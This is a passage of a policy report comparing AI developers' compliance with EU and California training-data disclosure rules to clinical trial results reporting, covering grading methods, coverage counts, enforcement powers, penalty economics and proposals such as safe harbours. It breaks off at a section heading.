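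*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a wider search for summaries from developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The researchers used search engines and AI search tools, and read model download pages, company legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then worked through a database of open-source models, and by 12 January 2026 they had five documents to assess.

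| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled the Phi-4 document as an EU summary. The researchers included it because its structure closely matched the template's and it appeared alongside the model, where a reader would expect to find a summary. Several sections were missing. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

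Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. A slow start was partly excusable, because the European Commission had published the template only nine days before the duty began. Open Future suggested that each company could also wait for a competitor to go first, since the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, and that the companies might have been reluctant to reveal that they all train on much the same public data.

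The researchers contacted the four providers that had published labelled summaries. Only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote their paper. It acknowledged the faults they had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

### Grading a summary

The researchers broke the EU form down into 242 questions, which they call metrics. For example, the form has a single field for the provider's name and contact details, but the researchers check separately whether the provider gave a name, whether the name identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether these are more specific than a general enquiries address. The section on crawled web pages accounts for 46 of the questions and the section on user data for 14.

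A grader gives each answer one point, half a point or zero, then multiplies this by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects the question's importance. The results go into two scores, each the percentage of available points earned. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether readers can obtain the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

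The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity group that runs the project, illustrates the weights in its *Methodology* with two questions, one worth 25 points and the other worth 1. A provider that answered only the first would score 25/26, or 96%, and one that answered only the second would score 4%. The minimum score is 95% for an A+, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C and 40% for a D+. Anything below 25% is an F.

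The lab chose the weights by judgement, and some are debatable. Ease of finding the document has a weight of only 1, although the researchers call finding summaries the largest challenge in their work. The date the model reached the EU market also has a weight of 1. A regulator should give it more weight, because nobody can tell whether a summary was late without that date.

The researchers count the form's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more, so a low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. They also assume that entries are correct unless the document contradicts itself, which means a false summary can still get a high grade. One researcher graded each of the first five summaries and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but the second had seen the first's marks, so this is weak evidence that independent graders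 would agree. Auditors of clinical trials avoid this problem when they check only whether a results page exists.

The scores also leave out questions that don't apply, which helps developers whose data is simple to describe. The form requires very little information about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained its model only on such data, could score highly while disclosing little.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that well-funded laboratories should be able to publish a proper summary if small teams can. This is persuasive for most of the form, but the first five summaries provide little evidence about the hardest part, which is describing data the developer crawled itself. Judging by the questions the graders skipped, the providers of Apertus and SmolLM3 had no crawling of their own to describe.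 SpeakLeash did, and its section on crawled data scored only 51% for usefulness. A large laboratory that crawls millions of sites has more to describe than any of these small teams had, but it also has far more staff, and its crawlers presumably record the addresses they visit.

### How many summaries are missing

In late March, still only four providers had published summaries, all of them small or open-source, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The large developers published theirs around 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes compliance five days after that date, and the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, describes it as of early December.

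| Date | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 39/59 = 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 80/126 = 63% |

Coverage here is the number of summaries found divided by the number found plus the number thought missing. The number found doubled in four months, but coverage stayed about the same because the number thought missing more than doubled. Reporting only the 80 summaries found, or only the 46 thought missing, would be accurate but would not show that coverage had hardly changed.

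The 63% is a rough figure, partly because the list of missing summaries is the researchers' preliminary judgement. They may have overlooked existing summaries, and they ask readers to send in any they find. The calculation also counts each published summary as one model, although a summary can cover several. The Apertus summary covers four, and Google publishes single summaries for broad families of models. If Google's existing summaries properly covered all 14 of its models on the missing list, coverage would be 94 of 126 models, or 75%. They are unlikely to cover all 14, since these include video and robotics models, but they may well cover some.

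OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how hard these cases are to judge. The company published a summary for the Luna version, but the lab could not find one for the Sol version. If OpenAI made Sol from Luna, it might not have to publish a second summary. In August, the lab announced that it aimed to treat such versions as separate models in future, which tends to add to the list of models without summaries.

Other problems with the count make coverage look too high. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported finding only one Chinese provider's summary, from MiniMax, although Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Huawei had recently released models. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published summaries. The December list of missing summaries contains no Chinese models, so the calculation omits any that are on the EU market without a summary.

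Microsoft also has a large effect on the total. It published 20 of the 80 summaries, several of them for models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which it released in 2023 and does not have to document until August 2027. Without Microsoft's models, coverage would be 60 of 105, or 57%.

The next table shows the tracker's December figures for some better-known developers. The grades exclude 16 summaries that the lab had not yet assessed.

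| Developer | Summaries found | Thought missing | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 0 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | None | None |

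These figures all resemble the ever-reported rate in trial audits, because they count a summary no matter when it appeared. Nobody has published an on-time rate. It must be lower than coverage, because a summary is due on the day of release and the researchers could find none for Gemini 3 Pro or Mistral Large 3 in January, weeks after those models came out, though both now have one. Someone could easily calculate the on-time rate for new models by checking each provider's website on release day and saving a dated copy. The researchers archived a copy of each of the first five summaries in case the providers later changed them.

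### What the published summaries leave out

Small and open developers produced most of the best summaries. The French company Pleias's summaries for its Baguettotron and Monad models earned an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the projects behind the open models Apertus and Luciole also did well. Most leading laboratories scored in the C range for transparency and the C or D range for usefulness. Developers were more likely to fill in the form than to give readers useful information. Of the 64 summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had graded by December, 15 earned a B or better for transparency and 11 for usefulness. Three earned a D+ or worse for transparency and 27 for usefulness.

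In August, the lab reported that it had not found a single provider that named the sites it crawled, although the form asks for the top domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train its Claude models, but a Reddit user could not learn from Anthropic's summary whether the company had crawled the site. Some companies, including Mistral, also failed to name their crawlers, and website owners need a crawler's name to block it.

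Most providers reported using Common Crawl, a web archive made up of separate collections from different dates, but not which collection they used. An author who knew the collection could check whether it contained her work, and so whether the developer might have used it. Without that information, she would have to search every collection, and a match in one would be weak evidence that the developer had used her work.

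The summaries were also vaguely worded. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter out illegal content. Such statements should be specific enough that someone could show them to be false. If a developer writes that it removed pages on a named blocklist, an inspector with access to the data could disprove the claim by finding those pages. But a statement that a developer "may" filter is true whether it filters or not, so an auditor could reasonably record that entry as blank.

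Some entries omitted obvious points. The section on removing illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material. The lab also found no mention in any provider's summary of the data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits over AI training.

The summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident. They recommend that the Commission's AI Office host every summary on one website and collect the information through an online form. They also suggest replacing some of the template's narrative fields with structured questions, because providers had filled in the template in quite different ways.

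Publishing one summary for a whole model family can also hide information. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often differed in important ways. Google's family summaries do not show which data went into which model.

Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes a separate collection of the published summaries and concludes that readers can learn more from it about the state of the regulation than about the models. The AI Office has begun to investigate. Its first formal requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

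### What developers posted in California

California's AB 2013 has no official disclosure form, and compliance with it is even harder to measure. Nobody has a list of the systems it covers, so nobody can calculate what share of them have published disclosures. The available evidence is mainly what a few large companies have posted.

OpenAI posted a short document, quoted by Shen and colleagues, stating that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. OpenAI had published nearly the same sentence about GPT-5, without the mention of synthetic data, five months before the law took effect. The company also wrote that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data and that users can opt out of having their data used.

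Google published one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, including advertising, search, YouTube and Gemini. The company acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Nearly all its competitors could say the same, so the statement does not help an author or a customer distinguish Google from them.

Anthropic provided the most detail of the three and tried to cover all the required topics, including how it acquired and processed data. xAI sued to block the law. A federal court denied its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three companies' documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

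In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) compares such documents to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Orr also doubts that longer lists of sources would help much, because a list does not explain why the developer chose them. For example, outsiders don't know how the large laboratories set the order in which their crawlers collect pages. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

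This is a good reason for researchers who study bias to want more than a list, but it is less convincing as a general objection. A photographer who wants to know whether a developer copied her pictures can use a list of sources even if it doesn't explain why the developer chose them. The California documents do not include such a list either.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A third measure covers what companies disclose voluntarily as well as what the law requires. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose AI model. Twenty of the indicators concern data:

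- Twelve cover how the company acquired the data. A company can earn points for naming its five largest sources of public, licensed, user, human-written and synthetic data, for disclosing what it paid for licensed data, and for describing the pay and protections of the people who produced new data.
- Three cover how the company processed the data, and why.
- Five cover the data itself: its size, its languages, the subjects it covers, whether a third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it from the description.

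Several of these go beyond both laws, such as those on data workers' pay and third-party access.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and companies scored particularly poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what its properties were. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

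Openness declined less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025, making several harder to satisfy. They also scored companies such as xAI, Midjourney and Alibaba for the first time, and all three scored low. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

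Some companies fare very differently on the Index and the EU tracker. IBM received the highest score in the Index's history, but the tracker lists four IBM models without a summary and none with one. Writer, also in the Index's top three, has two models without a summary and none with one. xAI tied for last on the Index, but both of its EU summaries received a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

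The two measures were taken a year apart, which may explain part of the difference. They also measure different things. IBM may have published much of the required information in its technical papers, just as many trial sponsors published their results in journals but left the registry empty. Publishing it there would be enough for readers who know where to look, but it would not meet the legal requirement or help people who rely on the official form to compare companies.

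### Missing filings and uninformative ones

The main problem with trial reporting was missing results. Sponsors that did report them had to fill in standard tables of numbers, which staff at the National Library of Medicine reviewed. The number of results in the registry was therefore a fair guide to how many trials readers could learn something from. No official checks a summary of AI training data before the provider publishes it, and many of its fields accept a sentence of the provider's own choosing, so a provider can file on time and disclose almost nothing.

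A stricter count would include only summaries that the lab graded C+ or higher for usefulness, C+ being the lowest grade it labels "adequate". By December, 20 of the 64 graded summaries had reached that level. If none of the 16 ungraded summaries does, 20 of 126 models have adequate summaries, or 16%. If all of them do, the figure is 36 of 126, or 29%. The compliance gap is therefore 37% if any document counts, and between 71% and 84% if only adequate summaries do. These figures depend on the list of missing summaries and the grades, both of which are uncertain, and a court might accept some documents that the lab would not. Even so, poor summaries contribute about as much to the gap as the 46 missing ones, and perhaps more, since there are between 44 and 60 of them.

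Compliance also differs by type of organisation. The trial sponsors that had the staff and routines for reporting did best, whereas some of the smallest AI developers wrote the best summaries and the richest wrote vague ones.

A shortage of staff cannot explain that. Open developers often publish their datasets anyway, so the summary reveals little more. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to stay vague about their data, and the largest companies are the most attractive to sue. Hiring people to track deadlines helped institutions such as Johns Hopkins report their trials, but similar hiring will probably do less to improve AI developers' compliance.

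In December 2026 the EU duty to publish training-data summaries was only sixteen months old, and the Commission had been able to enforce it for four months. Prayle and his co-authors searched the trial registry for their first audit more than two years after sponsors had to start reporting results, and found results for 22% of the trials they classed as due. The higher coverage for AI summaries does not mean that AI developers are more law-abiding, because there are far fewer models than trials, a summary takes less work than a set of results tables, and journalists closely watch the companies that produce much of the AI industry's output.

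The figures will become harder to interpret in August 2027, when summaries are due for models that were on the EU market before the duty began. Coverage could drop sharply that month even if developers treat new models as they do now, or rise if companies file a batch of short summaries for models that few people still use. Auditors should report older and new models separately from the start, with an on-time rate for new releases, and should record whether each summary names the domains the provider crawled.

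## Making sponsors and developers comply

In the United States, a sponsor that withholds trial results can owe a fine for every day of delay, but in practice the FDA has relied on letters. The EU can impose much larger fines on AI developers, although by early December 2026 it had not fined anyone over a training-data summary.

### From a reminder to a fine

A recent case shows how the early steps work. Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, tested its pregnancy-nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. In June 2022 it entered results in the registry's filing system but did not complete the submission. In March 2026 the FDA sent the company a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance. In such a letter, the agency describes an apparent violation, asks the recipient to file the results or explain why none are due, and warns that it will review the trial again after 30 days.

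If the results are still missing, the FDA can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, its formal finding of a violation. The agency posts the Notice online and sends it to NIH, according to *Open Up Your Eyes*, a guide by the law firm AGG. The responsible party then has another 30 days to file. After that, it can owe up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 a day until it files. The Federal Register (2026) lists each maximum as $15,107 after adjusting for inflation. The FDA can also seek an injunction or criminal prosecution. NIH can withhold or deny grants to those who have not reported earlier studies, according to UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), a nonprofit that campaigns for open trial results.

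| Step | What happens | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The FDA asks sponsors to check their trials | More than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026 |
| Pre-Notice | The FDA describes one apparent violation and allows 30 days | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of Noncompliance | The FDA makes a formal finding and allows another 30 days | Eight from 2021 to July 2026, and probably more since |
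| Civil penalty | The sponsor owes up to $15,107, then up to $15,107 a day | None |
| Loss of NIH grants | NIH withholds or denies money | NIH kept funding some researchers who had not reported |

The April counts come from FDA Law Blog. The Center Square, a news service, reported that none of the letters had led to a fine. In July the enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page still showed eight Notices and no fines. Five Notices went to companies, two to doctors and one to a foundation. None went to a university or to one of the largest drug companies.

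The FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay had already received a Pre-Notice, so its second letter was probably a formal Notice. If both October letters were formal Notices, the FDA has now issued at least ten.

### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

UAEM petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, fine sponsors that ignored Notices, and publish the Pre-Notices. The agency posted all its past Pre-Notices that December and promised to add new ones every quarter. In its formal reply, the FDA (2024) refused to commit to sending a set number of letters or imposing any fines.

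The agency's main reason was the work involved. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential files by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation, and the sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court. This is a lot of work for a first penalty of $15,107, although the daily penalties could eventually make it worthwhile.

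The FDA also said its staff had found few violations in more than 430 inspections. This is weak evidence of good compliance, since more than a fifth of due results were missing in outside counts. Fewer than 5% of Pre-Notices had come from inspections and complaints combined. Sponsors facing an inspection may well correct their filings first, and inspectors never visit most other sponsors.

The campaign group TranspariMED blames much of the difficulty on how the law was drafted. The share of results that are missing is also uncertain. An independent tracker put it at 21.5%, while the FDA put it at 29.6%.

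The FDA avoided this difficulty in March 2026 by sending reminders to everyone whose results appeared to be overdue, without first proving that the law covered each trial. TranspariMED had suggested this approach. The reminders concerned more than 3,000 trials. Sending Pre-Notices for that many at the rate UAEM had asked for would have taken 12 years.

The FDA does not seem to have published how many recipients then filed. It could still count them by comparing its mailing list with the registry, but some of those sponsors would have filed anyway. The agency could have measured the messages' effect at almost no cost by sending them to a random half of the sponsors first and to the rest six months later. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, has since left the agency, according to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, so it is unclear whether his successors will follow up.

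### How well letters work

Earlier letters appear to have worked quite well. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) describes a study of 57 Pre-Notices about missing trial information, in which sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit it. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) puts compliance after these letters at over 90%. Its authors belong to UAEM, which wants the FDA to send more letters.

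Such figures probably overstate what a mass mailing can do, because the FDA had picked these trials individually and checked that the law seemed to apply, and its letters named a specific trial and a possible fine. A randomised trial that Maruani and colleagues published in 2014 is a better test. Researchers emailed reminders to the people responsible for some overdue trials but not others. The reminders helped, but after six months only about a quarter of the trials in the reminder group had results, compared with about one in seven in the other group.

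A letter from a regulator should be more effective than one from researchers, at least while recipients believe that a penalty could follow. Acceleron Pharma received the first formal Notice in April 2021, after ignoring a Pre-Notice for nine months, but it was not fined. Each such case gives other sponsors a little more reason to discount the threat of a penalty.

### Journals, trackers and parliaments

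The most successful sanction in the history of trial registration came from journal editors, not a government. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include several leading journals, announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The policy applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and gave older trials until 13 September 2005 to register. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. Congress did not impose a broad duty to register until 2007.

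Many of these were older trials that sponsors registered in bulk, but given the timing, the journals almost certainly caused most of the increase. An editor could reject a paper without proving a violation in court. The leading journals also acted together, so an author could not simply take a rejected paper to another journal of similar standing.

The timing of the requirement also helped. A sponsor has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the results. If it doesn't register and the drug works, it cannot publish the trial in a leading journal. The editors did not require authors to post results in a registry. Such a requirement would have had less effect on the trials that matter most, because a sponsor with a failed trial may not want to publish it at all. This probably helps explain why sponsors registered trials more readily than they reported results.

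Public tracking puts a different kind of pressure on sponsors. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science in Oxford, lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. It also shows the fines the US government could have imposed and the amount it has claimed. Journalists have used such data to name institutions, some of which then hired staff and cleared their backlogs.

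In 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to British universities about their missing trial results and warned that it might call them to give evidence. Many then posted overdue results on the European register. Campaigners were publishing league tables at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the committee contributed. Universities depend on public money and a good reputation, which gave them reason to respond to both.

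Someone has to keep up this sort of pressure. The French campaign group Formindep (2026) wrote to the national medicines regulator about 25 trials that the regulator was responsible for, all with results due on the EU's newer trial database. Sponsors had not published results for 17 of them. The European Medicines Agency has since begun enforcement, sooner than campaigners expected, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

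### Paying for compliance

Fines and publicity will not help much when a hospital researcher's grant has ended and nobody is left to report the results. Fagan therefore proposes paying sponsors with few resources a modest fixed sum for each compliant set of results. Summaries would stay free to the public, and insurers, drug companies and AI developers would fund the payments through fees for access to a standardised, machine-readable version.

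Fagan estimates that hiring a medical writer costs up to $3,200 a trial. At that rate, paying for results from all 3,000 trials in the FDA's mailing would cost only $9.6 million. Paying for overdue results would reward sponsors for waiting, so a sensible scheme would pay only for future results filed on time, perhaps with a single amnesty for old ones. It should also exclude large companies, which can afford to comply and sometimes have a commercial reason not to.

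A similar payment might help a volunteer group that releases an open AI model, but it would not change the behaviour of the largest AI developers, because the cost of writing a summary is trivial for them.

### The EU's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so a company with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

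The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv later that month that the first requests for information had been sent, but did not name the companies. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The requests about copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary. Companies can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

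DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent are among the developers that have published summaries since early August. The Commission's requests may have prompted them, or the start of enforcement may have, and the Commission has not said whom it contacted. Even if developers are responding to the requests, they are not necessarily becoming more open, because a provider could satisfy the Commission's immediate concern by posting another vague document.

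The EU system has two advantages over the American one for trials. Its maximum fine grows with the size of the company, and a single regulator, the Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models, whereas the FDA and NIH divide the work for US trials. The Commission must still prove its case, and providers can challenge its fines before the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission has only about 126 known or suspected summaries to check, compared with thousands of overdue trials, so it can hardly claim that there are too many.

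### California's missing enforcer

AB 2013 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. Lawyers expect enforcement to come through California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation of another law. A private person can sue for an injunction or restitution only after losing money or property because of the violation, which a novelist would struggle to prove if a developer failed to post its disclosure.

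The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. If a developer fails to document one chatbot and the court treats that as a single violation, the maximum is $2,500, probably less than a lawyer would charge to review the document. If the court counted a separate violation for each of a million Californian users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

Courts have allowed very large counts of violations in other cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. That case involved misleading communications to doctors and patients, and it is unclear whether a court would similarly count each visit to a page with a missing disclosure. The legislature could settle this by naming an enforcer and setting a daily penalty for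 each undocumented system.

### What silence costs a trial sponsor

The expected penalty is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. The chance has so far been close to zero, although the fine for leaving one trial unreported for a year could reach $3.65 million at the original rate of $10,000 a day, or about $5.5 million at the 2026 rate.

By a rough calculation, the expected penalty for not posting a trial's results is much smaller than the cost of posting them. The FDA issued eight Notices in a little over five years, or about 1.5 a year. If about 3,000 trials are overdue at any time, each has about a one in 2,000 chance of drawing a Notice in a given year. If one Notice in ten leads to a full year of fines, which is a generous assumption, the expected penalty is $5.5 million divided by 20,000, or $275. Fagan estimates that posting the results costs $2,400 to $3,200.

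Even this overstates the deterrent, because the daily penalty cannot start until 30 days after a Notice. A sponsor can ignore the deadline for years, wait for the Notice, file within the 30 days and risk only the initial $15,107. Raising the daily amount would not increase the risk for such a sponsor, but charging it from the original deadline would.

If they did, the FDA would not have to fine many sponsors. A one-in-2,000 chance of a $5.5 million fine has an expected cost of $2,750, about the same as the cost of posting the results. One or two full-year fines annually among 3,000 overdue trials would therefore be enough for a sponsor that merely wants to avoid the work. But if bad results would cut the sales of a $100 million drug by 10%, the company would lose $10 million by publishing them, which is more than the full fine even if it were certain to be fined.

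### What disclosure could cost an AI developer

For an AI company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. A 10% chance of being fined 1% of that maximum has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which should more than cover preparing a good summary. If effort were the main obstacle, large developers would already have enough reason to write one.

The larger cost of disclosure is that rights holders might use the information to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so the company could in theory have owed far more. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent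 library of pirated copies. The settlement was therefore about how Anthropic got the books, which a good training-data summary would reveal.

Suppose our $50 billion company has similar books in its data and would have to pay $1.5 billion if their owners sued successfully. It thinks that naming the source would raise the chance of this by 20 percentage points. Full disclosure then has an expected cost of

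0.20 × $1.5 billion = $300 million.

A vague summary is cheaper for the company unless the expected fine for vagueness exceeds $300 million. If the fine would be the maximum of $1.5 billion, the company would have to believe it had more than a 20% chance of being fined before full disclosure became cheaper. If it expects a fine of $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, even certain punishment would not make disclosure worthwhile. These probabilities are invented, but a legislature that wants full disclosure has to consider both the expected fine and the cost of disclosure to the company.

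Meta's experience shows that disclosing training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. In its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, the company voluntarily named Books3, a dataset of pirated books, among the sources. Several authors cited this when they sued in July 2023. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, though competition could also explain the change. In 2025, after two years of litigation, a judge ruled for Meta on whether training on the authors' books was fair use.

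Developers with clean records have less to fear from disclosure. Bria AI had little to lose by writing a good summary because its data was fully licensed. Silence may therefore sometimes suggest wrongdoing, but rights holders would be unwise to treat every vague summary as evidence of it, since a company that has done nothing wrong can also be vague to protect trade secrets.

### Fewer gates

This is a third limit on the comparison with trials. Trial sponsors depend on several institutions that can demand registration. A university researcher needs journals to publish the work and funders to pay for it. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug, and must certify with its application that it has met the registry requirements. Knowingly filing a false certification is a separate violation.

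An AI developer can train a model with its own money, announce it in a blog post and sell it from its own website. Few of its customers ask for a training-data summary. A journal or conference could reject papers about undocumented models, but large developers no longer need academic publication to sell their products. Hosting platforms for open models could require a summary before accepting an upload, but this would mostly affect the open developers who already comply best.

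Sponsors have also had reason to fear lawsuits. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from Vioxx users, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* warns of growing litigation risk over missing results. But most trial results show that a drug has a modest benefit or fails, not that the sponsor did anything unlawful. Almost every large language model was trained on copyrighted text, and courts have not settled when that is lawful, so an honest filing is much more likely to help a plaintiff against an AI developer than against a trial sponsor.

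### Making disclosure safer than silence

One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that disclose. A weak version would stop plaintiffs from using a summary as evidence in court. This would achieve little, because plaintiffs could still use the summary to decide whom to sue and then demand the underlying records. A stronger version would cap damages for works in sources that a developer had accurately named. In the example above, a cap of $300 million would cut the expected cost of disclosure from $300 million to $60 million. Authors would bear the cost, so the law should require some payment to them in return. It should also exclude from the cap any sources that the developer knew were pirated, because otherwise it would reduce the damages for deliberate piracy.

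Lawmakers could instead put developers who fail to disclose at a disadvantage in court. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, a court would assume that a developer had copied a work unless the developer proved otherwise. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, lists such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development and considers the EU sensible to have avoided it. The worry is fair if the presumption applies to every developer, since a small one might have to disprove thousands of claims. It has less force if the presumption applies only when a developer's summary is missing or plainly inadequate, because a developer could avoid it by filing properly. The European Parliament called for new rules on AI and copyright in March 2026 (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026), so there may be an opportunity to add such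 a presumption.

Public buyers could make disclosure a condition of purchase without new copyright law. A health service could refuse to buy any AI system unless the developer of the underlying model had published a summary naming the domains it crawled. A hospital that did this alone would have little influence and might lose access to the best model. The journals succeeded because they acted together, and governments would probably have to do the same.

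Withholding access to the EU market is the strongest way to make developers comply, but the Commission will find it awkward to do this after a model's release. By the time it has investigated a missing summary, thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer. Checking before release would be easier. The EU could forbid cloud services and app stores to offer a new model there until its summary appeared in an official register. The check would have to cover the main required fields, including crawled domains, or developers would pass it with an empty form. The rule would also have to cover models that developers sell only through their own websites, which could otherwise escape the check. A few days' delay to a major release could cost a large developer more than many fines would, and the Commission would not have to win a court case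 first.

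## Deciding what may stay secret

A regulator that can require a company to file information must still decide how much of it the company's rivals may read. Drug companies raised this problem long before AI developers did. US clinical trial law addresses this problem by allowing delays and limited redactions, but it has no general exemption for commercial secrets. California's AB 2013 allows neither delays nor redactions, and xAI is asking a federal appeals court to block it.

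### Delays and redactions in trial law

The Final Rule lets a sponsor postpone reporting results by filing a certificate. One certificate covers products that the FDA has not approved for any use, if the sponsor is seeking or may later seek approval. Another covers approved products that the manufacturer is testing for a new use. The sponsor must file before the ordinary deadline, and the delay lasts at most two years.

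Suppose investigators take the last measurement of a new drug's main outcome on 10 June 2025, and the sponsor files a certificate on 1 June 2026. The results are then due by 1 June 2028. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 March 2027, the deadline moves up to 31 March 2027, 30 days after approval. Sponsors use these certificates fairly often. DeVito and his co-authors found about one trial with a certificate for every six whose results were due.

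Medical devices get extra protection because even a description of a trial can show competitors what a company is building. Sponsors register trials of unapproved devices on time, but the National Library of Medicine normally keeps each entry private until the FDA approves or clears the device.

Sponsors may also redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, unless the rule requires them to submit that information elsewhere. For example, a company could redact a passage about how it makes a tablet's coating, but not the trial's main outcome.

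Some companies argued that trial results for unapproved products were confidential. The Department of Health and Human Services replied that summary results are not trade secrets, and that Congress had authorised their publication even if they were commercially sensitive. The results tables show how many patients recovered and how many were harmed, without explaining how to manufacture the drug.

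### What drug companies learn from rivals' failures

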